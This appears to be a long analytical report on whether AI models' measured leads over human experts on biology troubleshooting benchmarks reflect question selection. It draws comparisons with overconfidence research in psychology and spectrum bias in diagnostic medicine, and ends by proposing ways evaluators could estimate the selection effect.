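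| Tacit-knowledge set | Practical know-how in the field | Meant to be obscure to outsiders | One of four options | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (group) | 63.3% (Astra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes added to unpublished protocols | Protocols not available online; expert review | Short written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% (Astra) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Gross errors added to published protocols | Common protocols | Short written answer | 42% (median); 54% (80th percentile or group) | 41.4% (Astra) |
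| Institute's biology troubleshooting questions | Common laboratory problems | Difficult by design | Open-ended written answer | 44% | About 84% (best model) |

Astra is well ahead of the experts on the VCT and TroubleshootingBench, level with a strong individual on the tacit-knowledge set, and just below the median expert on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. The largest lead in percentage points is on the Institute's common problems, so that lead can't have come from favoring rare faults when choosing questions.

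### Errors in published and unpublished protocols

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, each about a common published protocol with a gross error in it. The answerer reads what happened in the laboratory because of the error and has to say how to fix the procedure. An invented example is a PCR protocol whose copying step lasts five seconds instead of a minute, so short pieces of DNA give a band and long ones don't. OpenAI took the questions from a multiple-choice test by FutureHouse, a research organisation, and removed the answer options to make the questions harder and more realistic.

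OpenAI got its expert scores from 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median was 42%. All the models scored below that median in December 2025, but the best have since scored about the same as the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in July 2026, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Sol scored 44.4% in September. The September score is 2.4 points above the median, a difference of two or three questions.

The models still score well below 54%, but it isn't clear whose score that is. OpenAI first described it as the experts' consensus score, while the 2026 cards describe it as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. With 19 experts, the two scores could be the same, or one of the labels could be wrong. Depending on which label is right, the models trail either the group's consensus or only the best four or five experts.

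Like ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench uses protocols with introduced errors and requires written answers, but its protocols are unpublished and the errors can be subtle. The 80th-percentile score among its 12 experts was 36.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, Astra 48.4%, GPT-6 Sol 45.3% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 38.6%.

If 54% is the right 80th-percentile score for ProtocolQA Open-Ended, Astra scores about 13 points below a strong expert on published protocols and 12 points above one on unpublished protocols. A model that relied on having read the protocols should show the opposite pattern. The experts' score is about 18 points lower on the unpublished protocols, perhaps because a scientist who knows the published version of a method may never have used another laboratory's modified version. This is consistent with the idea that unfamiliar material widens the lead by lowering the experts'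 scores, but different people took the two tests, so some of the drop may come from who OpenAI recruited.

Astra also scored 7 points higher on the unpublished protocols. The experts' unfamiliarity can't explain that, but the answer keys might. ProtocolQA's questions were written as multiple choice, and without the listed options, a question may have several reasonable remedies when its key accepts only one.

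TroubleshootingBench may have a similar weakness. OpenAI believes the test is close to saturation, the point at which better models stop scoring higher, even though Astra answered fewer than half the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI attributed to saturation or noise. Refusals account for some of the lost marks. If scores do level off near 50%, many of the remaining questions probably lack a necessary detail or have an answer key that is too narrow.

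Unanswerable questions would shrink the measured lead, because neither the model nor the experts can earn marks on them. If only 70% of the questions were answerable, Astra would have solved 69% of those (48.4 / 0.7) and the 80th-percentile expert 52% (36.4 / 0.7), a lead of 17 points instead of 12.

### A test that experts in the field can pass

The tacit-knowledge set has the highest expert scores of the five tests. It has 60 questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25% on average. The group score of 80% comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. In December 2025, all the models OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the group score.

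The high expert scores are probably due in part to how the writers chose the questions. They wanted facts that would be obscure to anyone outside the field, which lowers outsiders' scores but not necessarily experts'. Both this set and the VCT are meant to test knowledge that is hard to find by searching, yet experts scored high on this set while the average virologist scored 22.1% on the VCT. Choosing questions that are hard to search for therefore doesn't have to produce very low expert scores. The VCT also requires the answerer to judge every statement in a list, which accounts for part of the difference.

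More recent models have come closer to the experts' consensus score. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2%, less than one question below it, and GPT-6 Luna scored 69.2%. OpenAI lists both scores as "cons@32", which normally means the most common of 32 answers from the same model. This makes the comparison more even, since both sides are scored by vote, but 32 answers from one model share far more mistakes than answers from different experts do.

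### The same models on different tests

Comparisons between tests are easier to interpret when the models are the same. Meta ran four models (its own Code World Model, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b) on several biology tests. All four scored below the experts on 82 questions from the original, multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. On three tests by SecureBio, including the text-only part of the VCT, Code World Model was about level with the experts and the other three scored higher.

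The strongest of the four, gpt-oss-120b, led the experts by almost 19 points on the VCT questions but trailed them on ProtocolQA. Progress between models can't explain this reversal, because the same developer tested the same model on both sets. The VCT's strict scoring is also an unlikely explanation. It can widen a lead, but a test-taker who judges individual statements less accurately would normally get fewer whole questions right too.

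The reversal must therefore be due mostly to the questions or the experts who answered them. We would expect this reversal from question selection, because SecureBio's tests target practical experience that is hard to look up, while ProtocolQA uses errors in published procedures. We would also expect it if ProtocolQA's experts had been better matched to their questions or had more time.

Meta also used BioLP-Bench, a test in which the model must find the one mistake that would ruin a protocol while ignoring harmless changes. This task is close to real diagnosis, and the models did poorly, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 25.0% and the others between 12.5% and 17.7%. But Meta gives no expert score for this test, and people might find it just as hard.

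### Common laboratory problems

The UK AI Security Institute wrote its troubleshooting questions to simulate common experimental problems. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. The first model to outscore them appeared in mid-2024, and every leading model the Institute now tests does so. The best systems score almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. On the biology questions, that would be a score of about 84% and a lead of about 40 percentage points.

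This result is the hardest of those compared here to explain by selection alone. Suppose the Institute's experts would score Δ points higher on ordinary laboratory problems than on these questions, and the model would gain β points for every point the experts gained. By the formula from the section on expert mistakes, the lead would vanish only if (1 − β)Δ were about 40 points. If β is 0.33, as estimated from the Spanish medical exams, Δ would have to be about 59 points, so the experts would need to score 103% on ordinary problems.

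Selection by difficulty could explain the whole lead only if β were no higher than about 0.29, and even then the experts and the model would both need to score 100% on ordinary problems. For Astra on the VCT, the same calculation gives possible scores. With β at 0.33, its 34-point lead would disappear if virologists and Astra both scored about 72% on ordinary virology problems.

The calculation is a rough plausibility check because it assumes a straight-line relationship and uses a β from a different profession. The questions are also less ordinary than the word "common" suggests, since they belong to larger sets of biology and chemistry questions that the Institute designed to be difficult. A working engineer has to solve more than 44% of common pump faults, so the Institute probably chose hard versions of common problems or marked the answers severely.

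The experts may not all have been laboratory specialists either. For the larger sets, the Institute recruited people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, and gave four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Someone with that background may know the science well but not have had to fix a failed experiment recently. A lead over such people would be weaker evidence of how models compare with an experienced bench scientist.

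### Relative and absolute leads

The Institute's figure of almost 90% is a relative lead, which can't be compared directly with the leads in percentage points used so far (absolute leads). It divides the absolute lead by the experts' score. If M is the model's score and E is the experts' score:

relative lead = (M − E) / E

A model that scores 60% when experts score 40% has an absolute lead of 20 points and a relative lead of 50%. If the scores were 40% and 20%, the absolute lead would still be 20 points, but the relative lead would be 100%. A filter that lowered both scores by 20 points would therefore double the relative lead but have no selection effect as this report measures it.

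Meta's results for gpt-oss-120b show the same thing in real tests.

| Test | Experts | gpt-oss-120b | Absolute lead | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 47.4% | 14.4 points | 44% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 48.1% | 17.1 points | 55% |
| VCT, text-only questions | 22.0% | 40.7% | 18.7 points | 85% |

The absolute leads differ by about 4 points, less than the 6-to-9-point margins of error on the model's scores. The relative lead nearly doubles from the first row to the last, mainly because the experts' score is a third lower.

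The expert baseline also limits how large a relative lead can be. If experts score E percent, a perfect score gives a relative lead of (100 − E) / E, which is 352% for a baseline of 22.1%, 127% for 44%, 85% for 54% and 25% for 80%. If the baseline were 54%, no model could match the Institute's relative lead of almost 90% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

Relative and absolute leads can rank tests in opposite orders. Astra's relative lead on the VCT is 152%, compared with almost 90% for the best model on the Institute's biology questions, but the absolute leads are 34 and about 40 percentage points. The absolute lead is more useful to someone deciding whom to ask about a failed experiment, because it gives the number of extra problems solved per hundred.

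On the Institute's whole set of biology questions, experts scored 38% and the best model did up to 60% better in relative terms, for a score of about 61% and a lead of 23 points. On the troubleshooting questions, experts scored higher and the model's lead was larger in both relative terms and percentage points, so a low expert baseline can't explain the larger lead.

### When models overtook the experts

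The date when a model first outscored the experts is the same under both measures of the lead, because both are zero when the scores are equal.

| Test | First model above the experts |
|---|---|
| VCT | February 2024 (above the median virologist) |
| Institute's written troubleshooting questions | Mid-2024 |
| Institute's troubleshooting questions with images | Mid-2025 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Between December 2025 and July 2026 (above the median expert, OpenAI's models only) |

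Models passed experts on the VCT only a few months before they passed experts on common laboratory problems. If choosing difficult virology questions had given models a very large advantage, we would expect a longer gap. However, the two groups of experts differed, and scores were rising so fast in 2024 that they could have risen many percentage points in a few months.

The Institute's image questions also cover everyday problems a novice would face when following a protocol, such as identifying colonies in a dish, handling contamination or reading an instrument. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions. Models took about a year longer to overtake the experts on the image questions than on the written ones, so whether a problem is presented as an image or in writing can matter a good deal, even when the problem is common.

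ProtocolQA Open-Ended took the longest, although its protocols are common and published. The dates therefore don't follow a simple order from rare faults to common ones.

### Real software incidents

ARFBench, a test outside biology, draws on real software incidents. Experts reportedly scored 72.7% on it and GPT-5 scored 62.7%, so the model trailed by 10 points. Using real incidents is an advantage over ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where a writer chose which faults to introduce.

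Incidents exclude bugs that an engineer fixes before anyone else notices, so they are not a random sample of software faults. Leaving out the incidents that nobody solved could also favour the experts, as with OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, more than a year before Astra. OpenAI's models took less time than that to pass the median expert on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, so although experts were ahead on ARFBench in 2025, they may not be now. Experts and GPT-5 both scored far higher on ARFBench than is typical on the VCT, so a test of real faults doesn't necessarily produce very low expert scores.

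### Refusals, judges and expert effort

Several other differences between the tests could produce gaps as large as question selection might. The effect of refusals is the easiest to measure, because OpenAI gives Astra's score both with refusals counted as wrong and with them counted as correct. Leaving out the refused questions gives a score in between. The middle column of the table was calculated by assuming that every refusal had earned no marks.

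| Test | Refusals wrong | Refused questions left out | Refusals correct | OpenAI's expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Tacit-knowledge set | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |

On the first three tests, Astra stays on the same side of the threshold however OpenAI counts refusals. On the tacit-knowledge set, Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 correctly. It trails the expert group by 17 points if refusals count as wrong and leads by 10 if they count as correct. Leaving out the refusals gives Astra 86.4%, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because the experts answered all 60 questions and the ones Astra refused may have been harder than the rest.

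The expert thresholds are also defined differently. Astra leads the average virologist on the VCT by 34 points but the 80th-percentile virologist by 25. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile for three tests and the group's consensus for the tacit-knowledge set, so comparing Astra's leads over these thresholds understates its relative performance on that set. For TroubleshootingBench, the threshold depends mainly on the scores of the third- and fourth-best of 12 people.

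Written answers need a judge, and the judge's rules can create a lead. Suppose an engineer and a model each have a 60% chance of naming the true cause of a pump fault as their first guess. The engineer gives only that guess, while the model adds four more, and its full list contains the true cause 85% of the time. A judge who accepts any answer that mentions the true cause gives the model a 25-point lead, even though both would repair the same share of pumps on the first attempt.

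The Institute uses language models to grade answers to its written troubleshooting questions, and it describes checking the quality of this grading as a continuing priority. If the models prefer long, thorough answers, that could contribute to the 40-point lead, because human experts seldom write more than they need to, especially late in a long test. Experts could help settle this by marking a sample of answers without knowing who wrote them, judging only the first remedy each answer proposes.

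Small tests add uncertainty beyond the run-to-run variation that OpenAI's confidence intervals cover. If the questions were a random sample, Astra's score would have a standard error of about 6 points on the tacit-knowledge set, 5 on ProtocolQA Open-Ended and 4 on TroubleshootingBench. The last figure is probably too low, because each protocol supplies three questions and a model that misreads the protocol may miss all three.

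Because the tests differ in so many ways, the difference between the leads on any two of them doesn't measure the effect of question selection alone. The comparison does show that a large lead doesn't require rare or unsearchable questions, since models have one on the Institute's common problems. It also shows that common material doesn't guarantee a lead, since models have little or none on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

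### Novices in the laboratory

All these tests share the problem that someone has to choose the faults. In laboratory trials, faults arise as people work, about as often as they would for anyone with the same experience. Hong and colleagues (2026) reported the largest such trial, the Active Site study whose transcripts showed models giving frequent incorrect advice. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

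If the two groups were almost equal in size, these percentages represent four and five people. The difference is too small to show that AI help made things worse. A rough 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so a very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

Requiring people to complete a whole sequence can also hide improvement on individual steps. Suppose a sequence has five steps and a novice has a 55% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 5% (0.55⁵). If advice raised the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all five would rise to only about 8%, and a trial of this size would probably miss that increase.

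The trial compared novices who had AI help with novices who didn't, so it doesn't contradict a model lead on written tests. Measuring the lead would take a third group of novices with access to an experienced scientist. If they also rarely finished, the obstacle would be their manual skill or lack of time, and the quality of the advice would matter little. If many of them finished, the models would look like much worse advisers than their test scores suggest.

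Even that third group would not isolate the selection effect. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, and carry out the remedy. In a test, the question already describes the problem, and nobody has to carry out the remedy. If a novice reports "no band" without mentioning that the control also failed, a model could give a poor answer to a fault it would have diagnosed correctly from a full description. That loss would remain even if the test's questions were a random sample of real faults.

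The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about its own studies. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is a correlation. Motivated people may ask more questions and work more carefully, and someone who gets further into an experiment has more to ask about.

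A comparison of written work gives firmer numbers. Non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as a group that used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply about 54% in the AI group. This is a substantial benefit for written work, but writing a procedure is a different skill from working out why one failed.

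The Institute's studies also lack the comparison needed to isolate the effect of question selection. Researchers could make it by recording every fault that arises in such a trial, giving the full descriptions to models and experts, and comparing the models' lead on all the faults with their lead on those that a test maker's filters would have kept.

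## Selected and ordinary cases in psychology and medicine

Psychology and medicine both have results on hand-picked cases that we can compare with results on ordinary ones. In psychology, the comparison started a long dispute about whether people overrate their own knowledge. In medicine, AI models lead physicians by a wide margin on published puzzle cases and by much less on ordinary emergency patients.

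### Overconfidence and misleading questions

In a standard experiment on confidence, people answer general-knowledge questions with two options and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Their *overconfidence* is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right. According to *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, participants in a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were 72.4% sure on average but answered 63.8% of the questions correctly, an overconfidence of 8.6 points.

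Warnings, rewards and clearer instructions did little to reduce the effect, and many psychologists took it for a flaw in human reasoning. One explanation was that people choose an answer and then search their memory for supporting evidence.

In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) blamed overconfidence on the choice of questions. They argued that people who don't know an answer rely on cues that usually work. A West German student asked which of two cities was larger might pick the one with a team in the top soccer league. Among pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A student who relied on this cue and felt 91% sure would therefore be right as often as they expected on pairs drawn at random.

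Question writers like surprising answers, so they don't choose questions at random. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it's Rome), but they probably wouldn't ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Suppose the soccer cue applies to 100 pairs of cities and gives the right answer for 91 of them. A writer who keeps all 9 misleading pairs and 21 of the others has a 30-question test on which the cue works only 70% of the time. The student still feels 91% sure and now looks overconfident by 21 percentage points.

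Overconfidence is people's confidence minus their accuracy, both as percentages, just as the model lead is the model's score minus the experts' score. Selection enlarges both differences because it lowers people's accuracy more than it lowers their confidence or the model's score.

### Random pairs of German cities

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this explanation with questions that nobody had picked. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 possible pairs. For comparison, they took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets. A second experiment used 97 new students and all 210 pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities.

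| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, selected questions | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 points |

In both experiments, accuracy was about 19 points lower on the selected questions than on the random ones, while confidence was only 4 to 7 points lower. Nearly all the overconfidence disappeared on the random questions. In the first experiment, half the students were also warned about overconfidence, and half were offered a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. The warning made no measurable difference, and the prize slightly raised confidence without improving accuracy.

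The two sets also differed in topic, because one covered general knowledge and the other only cities. To check whether this mattered, the researchers picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the 50 selected general-knowledge questions. Students were about as overconfident on both, so the topic made little difference. But picking hard questions had been enough to bring the overconfidence back, so perhaps difficulty caused it, and random sampling had reduced it only by making the test easier.

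After every 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had answered correctly. In the first experiment, their estimates were too low by an average of about one question for the selected set and about nine for the random city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that the students based their estimates on their experience of earlier tests, which are usually full of tricky questions. Someone who reads that virologists average 22.1% on the VCT may make the opposite mistake and take this for the share of laboratory problems that virologists can solve.

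Peter Juslin, a psychologist in Uppsala, developed a similar theory around the same time. In the title of his 1994 article, he attributed overconfidence to "informal experimenter-guided selection" of questions. As in the German study, he found almost no overconfidence on randomly sampled questions. People answered between 70% and 80% of those questions correctly.

### Overconfidence that random sampling left

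In 1992, Griffin and Tversky found overconfidence on randomly chosen questions too. They drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state ranked higher on a given measure. For population, people were 75% confident and 68% correct. For voting rates and levels of education, their accuracy was close to guessing and their overconfidence was greater.

*Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) used these results to argue that difficulty matters more than selection. It also cited 25 data sets that Juslin and two co-authors had collected, all with randomly sampled questions. Across the 25, average confidence roughly matched accuracy. But people were overconfident, by 7 points on average, in all five sets where they got no more than 65% right, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right. Overconfidence therefore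 seemed to increase with difficulty even when the questions were sampled at random. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard–easy effect*.

In their own experiment, Brenner and colleagues told 39 people about a student's personality type, for example that the student was extroverted, intuitive and decisive, and asked them to predict the student's answers to questions such as "Are you often late for class?" The predictions were right 59.6% of the time, but average confidence was 72.1%. The researchers had chosen questions about a wide range of activities and attitudes, so surprising facts can't explain the 12.5-point gap. However, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of random sampling, because it had no random set of questions for comparison.

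The answer format also affects measured overconfidence. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, reported three experiments designed to separate real overconfidence from statistical side effects. They found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions, but a great deal when people gave a range that they thought would contain the right answer. Overconfidence also varied between topics, but not with difficulty. These results support neither side completely, because some overconfidence was real but the hard–easy effect, on which Griffin and Tversky had relied, was missing.

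### How arithmetic can produce a hard–easy effect

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the hard–easy effect comes from the way researchers calculate it. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any chance error in measured accuracy also changes measured overconfidence. Suppose people are 75% confident about two sets of questions and would get 75% right on each in the long run. By chance, one set contains a few more misleading questions, so people score 70% on it and 80% on the other. People then look overconfident by 5 points on the first set, which seems hard, and underconfident by 5 points on the second, which seems easy, even though their judgment is equally good on both.

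The ends of the confidence scale add to the problem. Someone who is guessing can't report less than 50% confidence, so any random error in their reports makes them look overconfident. Random error makes someone who knows every answer look underconfident, because they can't report more than 100%.

To remove the first problem, Juslin and colleagues borrowed a method from Klayman and colleagues. They split each data set in two, using the questions in one half to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. They also corrected for errors at the ends of the scale. Before these corrections, overconfidence in random samples from their own laboratory fell by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in accuracy. After both corrections, it fell by 0.20 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors in them could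 add up.

Studies of how the model's lead varies with difficulty have the same problem. When experts do badly on an item by chance, the item looks harder and the model's lead looks larger. A test maker could avoid this by using half the experts to sort the items by difficulty and the other half to measure the lead.

### How much selection explained

Juslin and colleagues then reviewed studies from both sides of the dispute that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. They counted a set of questions as random only if the researchers explicitly reported defining a population and sampling from it. This gave 95 results from selected questions and 35 from random ones.

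| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard sets of equal difficulty | 10 points | 5 points |

The last row compares 29 selected sets with 12 random sets that were equally hard, with people getting 65% right on average. People were still twice as overconfident on the selected sets, so the difference is not just due to random questions being easier.

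Selection explains 8 of the 9 points of overconfidence in the overall averages, but only 5 of 10 in the matched comparison. The second estimate is probably too low. Misleading questions are hard because they mislead, so matching the sets for difficulty removes part of selection's effect. The first estimate could be too high, because the studies differed in many other ways and nobody assigned participants at random to one kind of question or the other. Juslin and colleagues were also defending their own theory, although the results they counted include those of Griffin and Tversky.

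The 5 points left on the hard random sets may come partly from real overconfidence and partly from the statistical effects described above. Sieck (2007) still cited Griffin and Tversky's result as evidence that selection can't be the whole explanation. That seems right, but selection accounts for at least half, and perhaps nearly all, of the effect on two-choice questions.

Psychologists had repeated the original finding for more than a decade before anyone tried randomly chosen questions. The repeat studies couldn't have revealed the problem, because they also used hand-picked questions. Likewise, several troubleshooting tests that all favour unsearchable faults would consistently show AI models ahead of experts, without showing that the lead holds for other faults.

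### Which cases count as ordinary

Random sampling requires a list to sample from. An official list exists for German cities but not for general-knowledge questions. Brenner and colleagues considered this a serious weakness of the theory and suggested studying natural predictions instead, where nobody picks the questions. They noted that earlier studies had found overconfidence in several of these, including physicians' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession.

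The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on the same problem in the 1940s. In one of his studies, an experimenter stopped a graduate student at intervals during her day, indoors and outdoors, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, contrast this with a laboratory experiment in which a participant puts his chin on a rest and compares white squares in a dark box. The laboratory gives the experimenter more control, but Brunswik's study shows how well people judge sizes in the situations they meet in daily life.

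Brunswik complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but then generalised from whatever situations they had created in the laboratory. The same complaint can be made about troubleshooting tests. Their makers report how many experts took part and how experienced they were, but adding fifty more virologists would make the expert baseline more precise without making the questions more typical.

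Invented cases can also change how experts work. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a study in which livestock experts judged the breeding quality of pigs. When the researchers described hypothetical pigs by combining eleven traits in a planned pattern, the experts' ratings depended on nine to eleven of the traits. Two months later, the same experts rated pigs in photographs, and fewer than three traits had a detectable influence. Part of the difference may be statistical, because traits are correlated in real pigs, which makes their separate effects harder to detect. But experts may also learn to rely on a few signs that real cases usually offer. A test question that lists ten details of a failed PCR may give them little chance to use that skill.

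### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have long known that a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the patients in the study. They call this *spectrum bias*, because studies often leave out part of the spectrum of patients whom doctors see. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978 in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, where they asked why so many tests looked excellent at first and then disappointed doctors. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that had raised hopes of a test for bowel cancer.

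Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. Researchers try it on 100 hospital patients, 90 with advanced cancer and 10 with early cancer, and it detects 89.5% of the cancers (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40). In a clinic where only 20% of the cancers are advanced, the same test detects 51% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40). The rate is lower only because the mix of patients is different. The practice-weighted scores discussed earlier are calculated the same way.

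Studies can also make a test look more accurate than it is by using healthy volunteers as the comparison group. A healthy student is easy to tell from a patient with advanced cancer, but doctors need a test that distinguishes cancer from other illnesses with similar symptoms.

Spectrum bias usually makes a medical test look better than it is because researchers start with clear cases. People who write troubleshooting tests tend to start with hard cases instead, which lowers everybody's score. The effect on the models' measured lead over experts depends on whose score falls further.

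### Puzzle cases from a medical journal

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes cases from Massachusetts General Hospital in which an expert works through a patient's symptoms and test results towards a diagnosis. The cases are meant to teach, so the editors favour ones that are rare, confusing or both. Like the VCT's questions, the cases are real problems that someone thought worth writing up.

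Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of these cases into an interactive test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The physician or model starts with a short description of the patient and asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model has access to the full case and provides only the findings requested. This is closer to real diagnosis than the VCT's format because the physician or model has to decide what to check next.

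OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly. Microsoft's system, which has a model play a panel of doctors with different roles, reached 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The 21 physicians, from the United States and the United Kingdom, had a median of 12 years' experience and averaged about 20%. The models' lead of 59 to 66 points is only a rough estimate because the physicians worked on 56 of the most recent cases.

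The physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or AI models, or consult colleagues, and few doctors would accept these restrictions in practice. Forbidding searches made sense because a search might have turned up the published case and its answer. But the ban also removed the marks that doctors would normally gain by looking things up, just as a search filter does. The physicians were generalists, who would usually refer a patient with such a puzzling illness to a specialist.

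Every patient in the set also had a serious or unusual illness. The study therefore couldn't show how often a model would suggest a rare disease for someone who had a common one or was healthy. A model that tends to suggest rare diagnoses would score well on these cases but could harm patients in an ordinary clinic.

### Ordinary patients in an emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with physicians on a less selective set of patients in *Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (2026). Along with several tests on written cases, they used the records of 76 randomly chosen patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two experienced physicians read the same text from each record and gave diagnoses at several stages, from *triage*, when a nurse first assesses the patient, to admission to a ward.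 Other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing their source.

The table compares these results with o3's on the puzzle cases.

| Cases | Physicians | Model | Model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal puzzle cases | 20% (average) | 78.6% (o3) | About 59 points |
| Emergency patients at triage | 50% and 55% | 67% (o1) | 12 to 17 points |
| Same patients at admission | 70% and 79% | 82% (o1) | 3 to 12 points |

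The lead on the emergency patients is at most about 17 points, less than a third of the lead on the puzzle cases. Roughly three-quarters of the difference comes from the physicians, who scored 30 to 35 points higher at triage than the generalists did on the puzzles. The rest is because o1 scored about 12 points lower at triage than o3 did on the puzzles.

We can't attribute this whole difference to the choice of cases, because the study of puzzle cases also used a newer model, different physicians and different scoring rules, and it didn't allow looking things up. Still, we would expect this pattern if choosing puzzling cases lowers physicians' scores far more than models' scores.

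When patients were chosen at random, the model still led at triage, where doctors have little information and have to decide quickly. By admission, the better of the two physicians was almost level with the model. Case selection can't explain this change, because the patients were the same at both stages. The physicians gained more from the extra findings than the model did. A troubleshooting test that gives only a short description of a fault might likewise favour models more than one that includes the full laboratory notebook.

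With 76 patients, each score has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points, so the 3-point lead at admission could easily be chance. The sample was also somewhat selected, because the study followed patients through to admission and apparently left out those whom the hospital sent home, many of whom would have had simpler complaints. Everyone worked from records that an emergency physician or nurse had written after examining the patient. A physician at the bedside can see how ill someone looks and ask another question, so the study doesn't show that o1 would outperform the doctors who treated these patients.

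### Consecutive faults in the laboratory

We can't tell from either field what share of the VCT lead comes from selection, because the psychologists measured confidence rather than a second test-taker's score, and the medical studies differed in too many ways. But studies in both fields show that selected cases can produce a large gap that mostly disappears on ordinary ones, and that part of a gap can remain. It would be wrong to dismiss the models' lead because SecureBio picked the questions, or to assume that the lead applies to every failed experiment.

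Medical researchers often study *consecutive patients*, meaning everyone who comes to a clinic with a given complaint during a fixed period, so that they don't pick the cases themselves. A laboratory could do the same with faults. For three months, say, its staff would record every failed PCR on the day it happened, including the ones caused by an empty reagent tube. They would write down what they knew before anyone had found the cause. A model and an outside expert would then each suggest what to try first, based on the same record.

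Writing the record early matters because people describe a problem differently once they know its cause. A biologist who has found that soil inhibitors ruined a PCR will naturally mention the soil and the failed control, but on the day of the failure may have noted only that there was no band. A description written afterwards can contain the clue that solves the problem, which could help a model that is good at matching clues to known causes more than it helps an expert.

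Some faults would never be explained. In a hospital, a later scan or the course of the illness often settles a diagnosis that was uncertain at first, but a laboratory may repeat the experiment with fresh reagents without finding the cause. If the researchers dropped those faults, they would again be selecting cases, this time ones that somebody could solve. They could keep them by scoring whether the suggested remedy worked instead of whether the suggested cause was right. Only one remedy can be tried first, so the laboratory would need to split the failed samples and try the model's suggestion on one part and the expert's on the other.

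## Estimating how much of a lead comes from selection

Recording every fault in a laboratory takes months. A test maker who has kept the rejected questions can estimate part of the selection effect much sooner by giving those questions to a model and some experts. The table lists this and four other steps an evaluator could take.

| Step | What it shows | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish counts for each stage of selection and keep a random sample of rejected items | How much selection could have changed the lead | Some record-keeping |
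| Test a model and fresh experts on kept and rejected items, then reweight | The lead on the item pool | Roughly $15,000 in expert fees |
| Plot the lead against difficulty | How much the lead depends on difficulty | At least two experts per item |
| Fit a model of ability and difficulty | Which kinds of item favour models unusually strongly | Many more expert answers |
| Sample faults from laboratory or incident logs | The lead in real work | Months of staff time |

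### Records of rejected questions

A test maker should publish how many questions each stage removed and why. A question that reviewers dropped because its answer was wrong should stay out of the comparison, since nobody can mark it fairly. A sound question that a search filter removed still describes a real fault and belongs in the question pool.

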